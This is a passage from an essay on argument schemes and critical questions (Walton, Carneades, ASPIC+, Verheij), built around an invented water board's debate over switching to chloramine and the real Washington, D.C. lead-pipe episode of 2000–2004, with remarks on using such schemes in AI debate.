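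To show that the pipes matter, the challenger could also cite evidence from real towns. *Changes in Blood Lead Levels Associated with Use of Chloramines in Water Treatment Systems* (Miranda, Kim et al., 2006) linked 7,270 blood-test records from Wayne County, North Carolina, to the age of housing and the source of drinking water. The results indicated that switching to chloramine may raise lead levels in children's blood, and that the effect is progressively smaller in newer housing. *Chloramine Catch* (Tibbetts, 2007) explains that water can pick up lead only where there is a source of it, which is much more likely in older houses. The Wayne County study is observational, and a house's age is only a rough guide to its plumbing, but no comparable evidence suggests that a new water tower makes any difference.

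### Washington, D.C., 2000 to 2004

The water board is invented, but something very similar happened in Washington. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers runs the Washington Aqueduct, which treats the city's water. A separate utility, then called WASA, delivers it. On November 1, 2000, the Aqueduct replaced chlorine with chloramine to meet new federal limits on by-products. The figures below come from *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water* (2007), a study for the Environmental Protection Agency. They give the 90th percentile of lead in samples from household taps, the level that about one sample in ten exceeds. Under federal rules, a utility must act when this figure is above 15 micrograms per litre.

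| Monitoring period | 90th percentile of lead (micrograms per litre) |
|---|---|
| July–September 1999 | 12 |
| July 2000–June 2001 | 36 |
| July 2001–June 2002 | 75 |
| January–June 2003 | 40 |
| July–December 2003 | 63 |
| January–June 2004 | 59 |
| July–December 2004 | 59 |

These are WASA's figures, except the one for 2000–2001, which EPA recalculated. The study's own figures for the last three periods are slightly lower, at 61, 58 and 51. According to *District of Columbia's Drinking Water* (2005), a report by GAO, which audits for Congress, the public heard about the problem only in January 2004, when local media reported that tests the previous summer had found elevated lead in more than 4,000 homes.

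The main source was the lead pipes that connected houses to the mains. WASA estimated in 2003 that 23,071 of its 120,000 connections were lead. In the mid-1990s the Aqueduct had raised its dose of chlorine to control bacteria, and the extra chlorine probably formed a crust inside the pipes of lead dioxide, which hardly dissolves. Chloramine is a weaker oxidant, so after the switch the crust probably came to consist mostly of other lead compounds. These dissolve more easily, especially when the water's pH is low, as Washington's sometimes was. In the spring of 2004 the city temporarily went back to chlorine, and WASA (2004) announced that chloramine was the likely cause, based on samples from those weeks. In August 2004 the Aqueduct began adding orthophosphate, which forms a protective coating inside pipes. DC Water's *EPA Lead and Copper Monitoring Results* credits this treatment with reducing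 lead in the city's homes.

The case also shows the value of asking whether the claim holds in C₁. WASA originally reported 8 micrograms per litre for the period that included the switch. In 2004 EPA discovered that the utility had left out some samples and that the correct figure was 36. Until WASA reported 75 for the following year, another town could have cited Washington as a city that had switched without trouble, and the official figure would have supported the claim.

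A challenger in 2000 could not have been expected to give the full explanation either. The Aqueduct's general manager, Thomas Jacobus, told The Washington Times (2004) that if chloramine had caused the problem, "we didn't know it at the time". The federal lead rule was based on the conventional understanding that a different kind of crust formed in the pipes. A debate rule that allowed only differences with a proven mechanism would have excluded the right objection. But people knew that the chemistry of water affects how much lead it takes up, since the federal rule already required utilities to make their water less corrosive. The objection "We have thousands of lead pipes, and you are about to change the chemistry of the water in them" should have been enough to justify a test.

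Such a lenient standard also lets in some far-fetched stories. Someone could claim that old water towers collect sediment and that chloramine might react with it. The judge can ask what observation each story is based on, but will sometimes have to choose between two that sound equally plausible.

### When two analogies conflict

The challenger can also use Washington as her own analogy. Washington too drew its water from a river and switched from chlorine to chloramine to reduce by-products, and its lead levels rose. Walton calls this kind of reply a counter-analogy. It shows that the similarities the manager relies on are not enough to make a switch safe, because Washington shared them.

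Under the critical question, the third case must resemble C₁, the neighbouring town. But it matters more to the board whether Washington resembles C₂, its own town. Washington, with 23,071 lead pipes, is not very similar to a lead-free neighbour, so on a strict reading the manager could dismiss it because of those pipes, even though they make it important. A debate that used this question as a rule should allow a third case that resembles either C₁ or C₂.

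The counter-analogy is also an argument from analogy, so the manager can look for differences too. Washington had used strong chlorine for years, and its pH varied and was sometimes low. The city had also obtained a lower minimum pH, which took effect four months before the switch. EPA blamed a combination of factors and noted that not every system with lead in its plumbing should expect to exceed the limit after such a change. If the board's town has always used little chlorine and keeps its pH high and steady, Washington's experience is a weaker guide.

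To decide between the two analogies, the judge first has to work out which factors affect the result. Walton gives the example of HYPO and CATO, computer programs that argue from past legal cases by comparing the factors for and against each side. The comparison depends on how relevant, or "on-point", those factors are. The neighbour might match the board's town in ten ways and Washington might match it in only three, but if one of those three is lead pipes, Washington is the better guide to lead.

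She should then check whether the cases conflict. The claim that chloramine can raise lead levels where there are lead pipes explains both why Washington had trouble and why the area next door did not. If that claim is right, she does not have to choose between the two cases, and the older streets are clearly more like Washington.

The conflict would be harder to resolve if the manager found a town that had lead pipes and switched safely. The judge would then need another factor, such as pH, that differs between that town and Washington, and she would need to know which of the two her own town resembles on that factor. If neither debater can supply such a factor, she cannot tell from the analogies whether lead will rise.

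Even then, the manager may need a stronger analogy than the challenger does. The Stanford entry distinguishes an analogy that makes a conclusion more probable from one that only makes it worth investigating. The manager wants to switch now, so he needs the first kind. The challenger needs only the second if she is asking the board to wait while the utility runs chloraminated water through a few pipes dug up from the older streets.

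## Argument from consequences and arguments about what to do

The manager's third reason for switching is that chloramine would leave fewer harmful by-products in the water. This is an argument from consequences, which supports an action by its good results or opposes one by its bad results. Walton, in *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences*, gives both forms and three questions. Slightly reworded, they run:

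- Positive form: if we bring about A, good consequences will plausibly follow, so we should bring about A.
- Negative form: if we bring about A, bad consequences will plausibly follow, so we should not bring about A.
- Critical questions: How likely are these consequences? What evidence supports the claim that they will follow if we bring about A? Are there consequences of the opposite value that we should take into account?

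Aristotle noticed that both sides of a dispute can use this pattern at once. Education makes people wise, which is a reason to seek it, but it also makes others envy them, which is a reason not to. On the water board, the manager uses the positive form when he mentions by-products, and a challenger uses the negative form when she warns that the switch will release lead in the older streets. Her argument also answers the third question about his.

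The three questions don't cover how large the consequences are. The manager could be almost certain that by-products will fall and still have a weak argument if the by-products were doing very little harm. The questions also don't cover whether the good result would happen anyway, for instance because the river is getting cleaner. A board member has to raise both points herself.

### The by-products argument in numbers

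Suppose the board measures harm in years of healthy life the town would lose over the next ten years. All the figures below are invented. The town would lose 20 of these years to chlorine by-products, and chloramine would save all 20 if it works as planned. The manager puts the chance of that at 95 per cent, citing a trial at the plant and records from many other utilities. He can therefore answer the questions about likelihood and evidence.

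The lead is relevant to the third question. A corrosion engineer estimates a 30 per cent chance that chloramine will break down the crust in the old pipes. If it does, the town will lose 100 years of healthy life.

| Consequence of switching now | Probability | Healthy years gained or lost if it happens | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer by-products | 0.95 | +20 | +19 |
| Lead in the older streets | 0.30 | −100 | −30 |
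| Total | | | −11 |

The manager is right that by-products will almost certainly fall, but the board should still vote against switching now because the less likely consequence outweighs that benefit. A judge who compared only the likelihood of the two predictions would pick the wrong side.

The challenger doesn't need to show that lead will probably rise. If *p* is the probability that it does, switching is better than keeping chlorine only when 100*p* is less than 19, so she only needs to show that *p* is above 0.19. But the three questions apply to her argument too, and the board should ask where the engineer's 30 per cent came from. If the true figure is 10 per cent, switching is better by nine healthy years.

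A frightening consequence can make people skip that question. Walton describes the shortcut in an article reprinted in *The Douglas Walton Reader* (Hundleby, 2024): this action may bring about C, C is really scary, so there is no way I am doing it. "Chloramine could poison our children" follows this pattern. It sounds just as alarming if the probability is one in a thousand, which would make the expected loss only a tenth of a healthy year.

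The manager can use the scheme to reach his conclusion without mentioning harms. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, finds Walton's approach neither effective nor truly justified, and notes that most of the schemes lack a premise that one could easily add. Here the obvious premise to add is that the good consequences outweigh the bad ones. The argument would then be much safer, but the manager could not honestly make it until he had surveyed every consequence. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, make a similar point about arguments that begin "all things considered". People cannot consider all things because they have limited time and imperfect information. Under Walton's scheme, the manager can instead speak first and leave somebody else to ask about harms, which works for the water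 board only if somebody thinks of the pipes.

### Slippery slopes

A slippery slope argument is an argument from negative consequences in which the bad outcome is several steps away. Suppose a resident tells the board, "If you let the utility change the disinfectant, next it will want to change the filters, then the testing schedule, and in the end nobody will be checking our water at all." The likelihood question applies to every step. If each of the three later steps has a 70 per cent chance of following the one before, each step is likely, but the chance of reaching the last is only 0.7³, or about 34 per cent.

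Walton (1992) argues that some slippery slope arguments, which many textbooks treat as fallacies, are reasonable and can shift the burden of proof. According to a review by van der Burg, he considers few of them outright fallacious. Walton wrote *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (2015) because the literature had distinguished many types without finding a scheme that fits them all. He identifies the common element as a grey area, where no clear line marks the place to stop, combined with a loss of control. This suggests asking whether we could stop partway, a question that the ordinary consequences scheme lacks. The water board votes on each change separately, so the resident would have to explain why the board could not refuse the next one.

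The lead warning also describes a chain, in which chloramine breaks down the crust, lead enters the water and children drink it. This fits the 1992 description of a slippery slope, a first step followed by inextricable consequences and a disastrous outcome. However, it falls outside the 2015 account because it does not depend on the board making further bad decisions or losing track of a vague boundary. The manager should not be able to dismiss a prediction about chemistry by calling it a slippery slope. *Living on a Slippery Slope* accepts that some slippery slope arguments are cogent, but recommends avoiding them in moral and political debate because people mostly use them to defend the status quo by making change seem frightening. If the lead warning counted as one, this advice would exclude the most important objection from the debate.

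### Goals and other ways to reach them

The manager could also begin with what the utility wants. Walton calls this practical reasoning:

- Premise: I have a goal G.
- Premise: carrying out action A is a means to realise G.
- Conclusion: I ought, practically speaking, to carry out A.
- Critical questions: Which of my other goals might conflict with G? What alternative actions would also bring about G? Which of all these actions is the most efficient? Is it practically possible for me to carry out A? What other consequences of A should I take into account?

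The last question brings in the lead, as the third question about consequences did. The most useful addition is the question about alternatives. So far we have compared switching now with never switching, but the board could also wait a year while the utility tests chloramine on a few of the old pipes. Suppose this test costs almost nothing and shows for certain whether the crust will hold. If the benefits of switching arrive evenly over the ten years, a year's delay reduces them from an expected 19 healthy years to 17.1. There is a 70 per cent chance that the crust will hold and the utility can switch. Otherwise it keeps chlorine and loses nothing compared with today. The expected gain from testing first is therefore 0.7 × 17.1, or about 12 healthy years, compared with −11 for switching now and 0 for never switching. Testing first is the best of the three options, but a debate confined to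 the three questions about consequences could easily have ended in a choice between the other two.

The alternatives to a proposed action depend on how the arguer describes the goal. Atkinson and colleagues imagine a man in Liverpool whose friend is about to leave London for Australia. The man plans to catch the 1.30 train, which reaches London at 4.15, and he could justify this in at least three ways. If he says he wants to be in London by 4.30, the alternatives are other ways of getting there, such as driving. If he says he wants to see his friend, he could drive to Heathrow instead and say goodbye there. If he says friendship requires it, a telephone call and an apology may be enough.

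The manager's goal is similarly ambiguous. If his goal is to use chloramine, the board has no alternative to compare it with. If it is to reduce by-products, the utility could perhaps filter the water better before adding chlorine. If it is to protect people's health, the same money might do more good replacing lead pipes, even if by-product levels stayed the same.

Value-based practical reasoning makes this deeper reason explicit. Walton's version adds to the scheme above the premise that my set of values supports G. He gives no separate questions for it, but refers to a much longer list that Atkinson and her colleagues have developed.

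### Sixteen questions about a proposed action

Their scheme divides Walton's "goal" into a new state of affairs, the features of it that someone wants, and the reason for wanting them. For the water board, it could be filled in like this:

- In the current circumstances R: the utility uses chlorine, which leaves harmful by-products.
- We should perform action A: switch to chloramine now.
- To achieve new circumstances S: everything that will be true of the town's water after the switch.
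- Which will realise goal G: fewer by-products.
- Which will promote value V: public health.

Distinguishing S from G is useful because S includes effects that nobody wants. If the switch releases lead, the lead is part of S even though the manager's goal does not mention it. A debater who has to describe S is therefore more likely to think about side effects than one who only has to name a goal.

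Atkinson and colleagues start from four questions that Walton published in 1996, add three and split most of the seven into parts. This gives four questions about whether the action will achieve the goal in the actual circumstances, three about alternatives, two each about other values, side effects, the link between goal and value, and whether the results are possible, and one about whether the action itself is possible. The total is sixteen. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, number the same sixteen in a plain list. They fall into four groups:

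| What the dispute is about | Questions |
|---|---|
| Facts | Are the circumstances as described? Are such circumstances possible? Is the action possible? |
| Effects | Will the action have the stated consequences? Are those consequences possible? Will they include the goal? Is the goal achievable at all? Does the action have a side effect that harms the value it is meant to promote? Does it have a side effect that harms some other value? Does it promote some other value? |
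| Values | Does the goal promote the stated value? Is that value a legitimate one? |
| Alternatives | Is there another way to bring about the same consequences? Another way to achieve the same goal? Another way to promote the same value? Does the action rule out a different action that would promote some other value? |

Some questions on the list are not objections to the action. Someone who points out that chloramine would also save money agrees with the manager about what to do but offers a different reason. The lead comes up under the question about side effects on the same value, because the manager recommends the switch for the sake of public health, which lead damages.

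The boundaries between the groups are not fixed. Atkinson and colleagues sort the questions by what it would take to settle them. Four concern what is true, seven what is best, and five representation, meaning the language and logic that the two sides use. They put "Does the goal promote the stated value?" among the questions of truth, but a year later Atkinson and Bench-Capon described it as revealing a difference in how people value states of affairs. Both descriptions can be right, because whether fewer by-products improve public health is partly a medical question and partly depends on what the board means by public health. In *States, goals and values* (2016), Atkinson and Bench-Capon revised their approach so that it could record disagreements over what counts as fulfilling a goal or promoting a value.

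For cases where the result depends on someone else, the 2007 paper adds a seventeenth question, whether the other party will do its part. If the manager's plan is safe only when homeowners replace their own lead pipes, the board should ask whether they will. The original scheme also covered only the state immediately after the action, but the water might be clean the day after the switch and contain lead a year later, once the crust has worn away. Atkinson and Bench-Capon set out to remove this limitation in *Taking the Long View*.

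A list this long is hard for ordinary people to use. Atkinson and colleagues wrote a program in which two people could argue about an action under their rules, and found that casual users would need to know the underlying theory to choose the right move. An uncooperative player could also stall the discussion without breaking a rule. They then built an online forum that leads users through a justification and invites them to disagree at selected points, without needing to know the scheme.

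Another solution may be a shorter list of questions for one subject. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a scheme for medical treatments that has only four questions: whether the treatment has failed this patient before, whether it has caused the patient side effects, whether any fact about the patient counts against it, and whether there are alternatives. The third would serve the water board well. A layperson can ask "Does anything about this town make the treatment dangerous?", and that question points much more directly to the pipes than a general one about side effects.

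### When both sides have good answers

Suppose the utility tests some pipes, with less conclusive results than before, and everyone now agrees that the chance of a lead problem is 10 per cent. The expected loss from lead falls to 10 healthy years, against an expected gain of 19 from fewer by-products. One board member wants the town as a whole to lose as few healthy years as possible, so she votes for the switch. Another votes against it because he thinks it is unfair for children in the older streets to bear almost all the lead risk so that everyone else can have slightly cleaner water.

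Both of them can answer the questions about values. The switch promotes public health, keeping chlorine promotes fairness, and both values are legitimate. Each can admit that their choice harms the value the other cares about. They agree on every probability in the calculation, so asking the questions again will not help. The critical questions identify exactly where the two disagree, but they don't determine whose value should come first.

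Atkinson and colleagues expect such disagreements and do not regard them as failures of reasoning. They quote the philosopher John Searle, who argues that perfectly rational people with perfect information will still disagree because their values and interests differ. In their own example, three software agents, Jay, Kay and El, must choose a treatment for a patient at risk of blood clots. Kay proposes doing nothing because it is cheap. Jay replies that Kay is wrong about the state of the patient's blood, that doing nothing would be unsafe, and that aspirin would help. But aspirin is dangerous for someone with a history of gastritis unless a protective drug is available. Only Kay knows about the patient's gastritis, and only El knows that the drug is available. Once they share this information, they can agree that aspirin is safer and doing nothing is cheaper, but they still have to decide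 whether safety matters more than cost.

Bench-Capon developed a method that always finds exactly one non-empty set of arguments for an agent to accept, but the agent must first rank its values. Searle argues that people often have no such ranking in advance and work out what they prefer by reasoning about the choice. The two board members may not have thought about how to compare fairness with total health until the question of the pipes came up.

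Sometimes an institution decides whose ranking counts. Atkinson and colleagues give the example of government, where advisers establish the facts and ministers choose between the options according to their own values. A town could likewise let corrosion specialists estimate the chance of lead and leave the ranking to its elected board. An AI debate before a single judge has no such division built in. If the judge rules for the switch in this last version of the case, she has ranked total health above fairness, perhaps without noticing. The debate would be more informative if it ended with the facts on which both sides agree and the ranking on which the choice depends. Similarly, in the program that Atkinson and colleagues wrote, a dialogue can end once the users have found the source of their disagreement.

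### Judging a claim by its consequences

Consequences are relevant to whether the board should switch, but not to whether chloramine releases lead. Suppose the manager says, "If people hear there is lead in the water, they will panic and stop trusting the utility, so there can't be a lead problem." He may be right about the panic, but that isn't evidence about whether the pipes are releasing lead.

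Logic textbooks call this mistake the fallacy of *argumentum ad consequentiam*. Walton discusses an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which someone argues that the United States had justice on its side in the Mexican War because questioning this is unpatriotic and would comfort the country's enemies. According to Walton, these premises could support the conclusion that people should not question the justice of the war in public, but not the conclusion that the war was just. The two conclusions are easy to confuse, though only the second is about the war itself. The manager's worry about panic is likewise a reason to think carefully about how to announce a lead problem.

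Walton explains the mistake as a shift between two kinds of conversation, in which one party stops discussing what is true and starts discussing what it would be prudent to do. The opposite shift can be proper. A legislature debating whether to build a dam may pause to ask engineers and ecologists what the dam would do, since it needs the facts before it votes. The water board must do this too, so its debate will contain both factual claims and recommendations. A judge therefore has to check whether each argument's conclusion is a factual claim or a recommendation. "The switch will harm children" is a relevant reason against switching, but "that claim will harm the utility" is no reason to think the claim is false.

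Consequences can still affect how much evidence the board should require before it acts, even though the size of a harm doesn't change how likely it is. With the figures above, a 20 per cent chance that lead will rise is enough to make switching now worse than keeping chlorine, because the harm would be so large. If the rise in lead would take only 10 healthy years from the town, switching would be worthwhile even if lead were certain to rise.

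## What a critical question does to an argument

Suppose the challenger asks the manager whether the chemist is honest. She gives no reason for asking, and he replies "Of course" without giving evidence. It is unclear whether the chemist's memo still counts as a reason to switch. Chris Reed ran into this problem in 2001, when he asked Walton whether critical questions could go on an argument diagram as statements. Walton recalls in *On a razor's edge* that he could not see how, because some questions defeat an argument merely by being asked, while others need evidence to defeat it.

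### Is asking enough?

Under one simple rule, which *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* follows, asking any of the six questions suspends the argument until the proponent answers it successfully. A challenger who knew nothing against the chemist and nothing about water could therefore keep the argument suspended for the whole debate. To answer "Is she honest?", the manager would have to show that the chemist has told no lies in fifteen years at the utility, and the challenger could then ask whether she was also careful.

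Under the opposite rule, a question has no effect until the challenger produces evidence. This protects unsupported claims. Suppose the chemist had run no tests and relied on a hunch. The challenger would have to prove that no tests exist, although any records would be in the utility's files. The hunch would even be safer than a real study, because a challenger can criticise a study's methods and numbers.

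Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, call these two rules the shifting burden theory and the backup evidence theory. They apply one rule to some critical questions and the other to the rest.

### Three places to attack

The chemist's argument has three premises: she is an expert on disinfection by-products, lead at the tap falls within that field, and she says in her memo that the switch will not raise it. The conclusion is that the switch will presumably not raise lead at the tap.

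A premise attack is a reply that a premise is false or unsupported. An example is "Lead at the tap is a matter for corrosion specialists," which denies that the subject falls within the chemist's field.

Someone making an inference attack accepts the premises but denies that they support the conclusion in this case. In the standard example, from the philosopher John Pollock, an object's looking red is normally a reason to think it is red, but not if a red light is shining on it. In the water board example, suppose the supplier of chloramine has promised the chemist a bonus if the board votes to switch. She would still be an expert and would still have written the memo, but her word would no longer be much of a reason to accept the conclusion.

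A conclusion attack is a separate argument for the opposite conclusion, such as "A corrosion engineer ran chloraminated water through a pipe from one of our older streets, and it picked up lead." This argument would be just as strong if the chemist had never written anything.

In formal work, the terms for these attacks are undermining, undercutting and rebutting. The last term can mean something different in older work. Gordon and colleagues point out that what Toulmin called a rebuttal is an exceptional circumstance, which Pollock would have classed as an undercutter.

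A judge needs to know which kind of attack has succeeded, because that determines what the board has reason to believe. A successful premise attack or inference attack removes the manager's reason for thinking the water will be safe, but gives the board no reason to think it will be dangerous. The object under the red light may still be red, and a chemist with a bonus may still be right about lead. If the manager replies, "But you haven't shown that lead will rise," he is correct, but his argument is still defeated. Only a conclusion attack has to show that lead will rise, and the judge then has two arguments to compare.

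### Premises, assumptions and exceptions

Gordon and colleagues did find a way to put critical questions on the diagram. In Carneades, each question becomes a premise of the argument, but there are three kinds of premise:

- An ordinary premise needs support from the proponent even if nobody questions it.
- An assumption holds until someone questions it, after which the proponent must support it.
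- An exception defeats the argument only if the challenger gives evidence that it holds.

A case from Dutch civil law illustrates ordinary premises. A plaintiff claims to have a contract because he made an offer and the defendant accepted it. Even if the defendant says nothing, the plaintiff must back up both claims with evidence. If he then produces witnesses and the defendant still says nothing, the court must accept his account.

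The table shows what happens when someone questions each kind of premise but offers no evidence.

| Kind of premise | Before anyone questions it | After a bare question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Holds only if the proponent has supported it | No change |
| Assumption | Holds | Holds only if the proponent supports it |
| Exception | Does not count against the argument unless someone has shown that it applies | No change |

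So a question asked without evidence makes a difference only when it concerns an assumption. The proponent already had to support an ordinary premise, and the challenger still has to give evidence for an exception. Once the judge has accepted or rejected a statement, her decision is final for every kind of premise.

This still leaves open how much support is enough. Carneades gives every statement a proof standard, and Gordon and colleagues define three. Take the assumption that the chemist's claim about taps is based on evidence. The challenger questions it, the manager points to her year of laboratory tests, and the challenger replies that all the samples came from the plant. Whether the assumption survives depends on the standard:

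- Scintilla of evidence: the statement needs at least one argument in its favour whose premises all hold. The laboratory tests are enough.
- Best argument: some argument for the statement must outrank every surviving argument against it. The assumption fails unless the judge ranks the tests above the objection about the samples.
- Dialectical validity: there must be an argument for the statement and no surviving argument against it. The assumption fails for as long as the objection stands, however the judge ranks the two.

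A rule that the manager must "answer" critical questions is therefore incomplete. Under the weakest standard, he could answer this question by mentioning the tests, and the plant samples would not weaken his case. A statement and its opposite can also both meet that standard, which cannot happen under the other two.

Lawyers also distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. Gordon and colleagues use the example of a murder trial in which the defence has admitted the killing and the malice but claims self-defence. One witness testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, and a prosecution witness testifies that the defendant had time to run away. If the jury has no reason to prefer either witness, the claim of self-defence stands, because the prosecution has to persuade the jury that it is false. In a civil suit over the same killing, the defendant would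 have to persuade the court that the claim is true, and would fail on the same evidence.

The same thing could happen before the water board. Suppose the challenger finds the chemist's name on the supplier's list of paid consultants, and the manager says this is another woman with the same name. Treating untrustworthiness as an exception requires the challenger to produce evidence first, and she has. But it does not determine who loses if the judge cannot tell whose account is right. Carneades can represent either answer, but it has no dialogue rules of its own, so whoever designs the debate has to choose.

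### Sorting the six questions

Gordon and colleagues treat the choice of premise type as a matter of policy, and compare working out the policy behind an existing scheme to interpreting legislation. Their general principle is that the side with better access to the evidence should produce it. They make untrustworthiness an exception because it is easier to document one lie than to prove that someone has never lied. They treat disagreement among experts the same way. Experts are generally credible and usually have evidence for what they say, so a board can assume each of these until someone questions it.

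Earlier authors sorted the questions somewhat differently. Walton and Gordon (2005), in *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument*, held that four of the six weaken an argument just by being asked, while the questions about trustworthiness and consistency need evidence to do so. Verheij (2003), in *Dialectical argumentation with argumentation schemes*, classified critical questions by their role. *On a razor's edge* reproduces a later Carneades catalogue. The table starts from the 2007 version and marks the main differences.

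| Question | Type in Gordon and colleagues | Who must produce evidence | Where others differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Assumption (E is a credible expert) | Proponent, once asked | The later catalogue drops this assumption and keeps only the ordinary premise that E is an expert |
| Field | Ordinary premise | Proponent, from the start | On Verheij's account the question is redundant, since it repeats a premise |
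| Opinion | Ordinary premise | Proponent, from the start | Redundant on Verheij's account, for the same reason |
| Trustworthiness | Exception | Challenger | *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* makes the proponent answer without any evidence from the challenger |
| Consistency | Exception | Challenger | Verheij treats disagreement among experts as a separate argument about the conclusion; *Diagramming* again makes the proponent answer |
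| Backup evidence | Assumption | Proponent, once asked | Walton and Gordon and the later catalogue agree |

The most important entry for the water board is the one for the field question. Because this question concerns an ordinary premise, the manager has to show, without being asked, that lead at the tap falls within the chemist's field. If the premise were an assumption, her memo would stand unless somebody on the board thought to question that point. If it were an exception, the challenger would have to prove that by-products and corrosion are separate fields.

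The disagreement over consistency also has practical effects. Suppose a retired chemist in another state says, without giving reasons, that the switch will raise lead levels. If inconsistency with other experts is an exception, the challenger only has to show that the chemist disagrees, and the argument from the memo may drop out altogether. If it is a conclusion attack, the judge compares the two experts, and the chemist's unsupported claim may well lose. Verheij treats it as a conclusion attack, which is better suited to a debate because a determined challenger can find one dissenting expert on almost any contested subject. Carneades can also represent the dispute this way, as one argument for a statement and another against it.

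### Schemes as rules in ASPIC+

ASPIC+ is a framework for specifying formal systems of argument. Modgil and Prakken explain that it has strict inference rules, whose premises guarantee the conclusion, and defeasible ones, whose premises only create a presumption in its favour. According to Bex and Reed (2011), Prakken has shown that argument schemes are often, though not always, generalised rules of inference. The expert scheme can be written as a defeasible rule with slots for an expert E, a field D and a statement A:

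expert(E, D), within(A, D), asserts(E, A) ⇒ A

Filling the slots with the details of the chemist's argument gives one instance, which we can call *r*:

*r*: expert(*c*, *b*), within(*a*, *b*), asserts(*c*, *a*) ⇒ *a*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *c* is the chemist, and *b* is the field of disinfection by-products.
- *a* is the statement that the switch will not raise lead at the tap.
- expert(*c*, *b*) means that the chemist is an expert in that field, within(*a*, *b*) that the statement belongs to it, and asserts(*c*, *a*) that she asserts the statement.
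- The commas mean "and".
- ⇒ means "so, presumably". A strict rule would have → instead.
- *r* is the name of the rule. Having a name for it makes it possible to argue about whether the rule applies in this case.

With ¬ for "not", each kind of attack is an argument for a different statement. A premise attack could be an argument for ¬within(*a*, *b*), that lead at the tap is not a question about by-products. An inference attack is an argument for ¬*r*, that the rule does not apply here. If the chemist stood to get a bonus from the supplier, for example, the challenger could use the rule bonus(*c*) ⇒ ¬*r*. A conclusion attack is an argument for ¬*a*, that the switch will raise lead. It can use the expert scheme again, this time with a corrosion engineer *k* and the field of pipe corrosion *p*:

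expert(*k*, *p*), within(¬*a*, *p*), asserts(*k*, ¬*a*) ⇒ ¬*a*

In this approach, the challenger uses a critical question to decide what kind of argument to look for. ASPIC+ uses a theory Phan Minh Dung published in 1995 to decide which arguments are acceptable. Roughly, an argument is acceptable if acceptable arguments defeat all its attackers. Suppose the challenger uses the consultant list to argue that the rule does not apply, and the manager then produces records showing that the consultant is someone else. His reply defeats the challenger's argument, so the argument from the memo is acceptable again, although nobody has said anything new about lead.

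In Dung's theory, an argument is either acceptable or not. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (Grossi and Modgil, 2018) extends the theory so that the number of attackers and defenders affects an argument's rank. In the paper's example, a prosecutor argues that a suspect is guilty because he had both motive and opportunity. The presumption of innocence is better defended if the defence answers both points than if it answers only one. Counting defenders can overstate an argument's support, however. If the manager defended the chemist with statements from five colleagues who had all read the same plant results, he would have five defenders but only one piece of evidence.

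In ASPIC+, a bare question cannot attack anything because it is not an argument. If the manager states that the chemist has evidence, the statement stands until someone argues against it. ASPIC+ alone therefore puts the burden on the challenger for every question, which is the rule that protected the hunch. Carneades was designed to avoid this by tracking what each side has stated, questioned and conceded. A debate could use the ASPIC+ rule to identify which part of the argument a challenge concerns and the Carneades premise type to determine who must produce evidence.

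### Verheij's four roles

Verheij also compares schemes to rules of inference, and he distinguishes four things that a critical question can do:

- Question a premise: is the person really an expert?
- Point to an exception: did the expert make a mistake?
- State a condition for using the scheme at all.
- Point to other arguments about the conclusion: do other experts deny it?

Critical questions about premises, exceptions and other arguments correspond respectively to attacks on the premises, the inference and the conclusion. Questions about the conditions for using a scheme are a fourth kind. Verheij's example is the legal rule that a person who has committed a crime punishable by *n* years of imprisonment may receive up to *n* years. A justification, such as force majeure, is an exception to this rule. A condition for using the rule is that the person has come before a qualified criminal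 judge. An exception blocks a rule that would otherwise apply, but if a condition is not met, nobody is entitled to use the rule at all. For expert opinion, a natural condition would be that the expert's field is known to reach reliable results on questions of this type.

Verheij also observes that questions about premises, and about other arguments for or against the conclusion, can be asked of any argument, whatever its scheme. Removing them from the expert list eliminates the expertise, field, opinion and consistency questions, leaving only trustworthiness and backup evidence. In an AI debate, once a debater has filled in the slots of a scheme, a program could generate most of the standard questions by asking whether each premise is true and whether anything supports the opposite conclusion. The catalogue mainly adds exceptions and conditions.

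The board still needs the field question to catch the chemist's mistake, so people should not necessarily use a list of two. Walton and Gordon say the repetition arises because critical questions mix knowledge of when a scheme applies with advice on how to criticise an argument.

Walton and Gordon have a more serious objection to how Verheij handles the burden of proof. In DefLog, Verheij's logic, the slightest argument for an exception can defeat an argument, while a condition needs support even if nobody has questioned it. They compare this with an unsettled issue in American law. A man falls on a dark stairway and sues the building's owner, who says she mailed him a letter warning that some of the lights were out. The law presumes that a properly addressed and stamped letter arrives. The man says he checks his mail every day and never received it. Under the "bursting bubble" theory, any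 such evidence defeats the presumption. Under a rival theory, he must show that the letter more likely than not never came. DefLog builds in the bursting bubble theory for exceptions, while Gordon's model lets the parties argue about which standard applies.

### What makes a challenge legitimate

A usable definition can draw on all of these accounts. A challenge to an argument is legitimate if it meets three conditions:

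1. It identifies the premise, the inference or the conclusion that it concerns.
2. It has a possible answer that would weaken the argument.
3. The challenger has produced whatever evidence a challenge of that type requires.

The evidence a challenger needs depends on the type of challenge. She needs none to question an assumption, or an ordinary premise that the proponent has not yet supported. Once the proponent has given adequate support, the challenger needs a reason to continue and cannot simply repeat the question. She needs some evidence from the start to claim that an exception applies, and an argument of her own to attack the conclusion. She sometimes also has to explain why the answer to her question matters, since a judge who knows little about pipes may not see why it is important where the chemist took samples.

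The following three challenges to the chemist's argument are legitimate.

The question "Has she ever worked on what water does to pipes?" concerns the premise that lead at the tap is within her field. The answer is no, which undermines the premise. The challenger needs no evidence, because the manager should already have supported the premise.

The objection "Her name is on the supplier's list of paid consultants" challenges the inference from her word to the conclusion. If the supplier is paying her, her word is weaker support for the conclusion, and the list is evidence of payment. A challenge is legitimate if it deserves an answer, so this one is legitimate even if the manager can defeat it by showing that the consultant on the list is someone else.

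The objection "Our older streets have lead pipes, and lead rose in Washington after the same change" is a conclusion attack with its own evidence. None of the six questions mentions pipes, but the definition does not require a challenge to come from a list. The manager can still look for differences between the two cities.

The next three fail, each because of a different condition.

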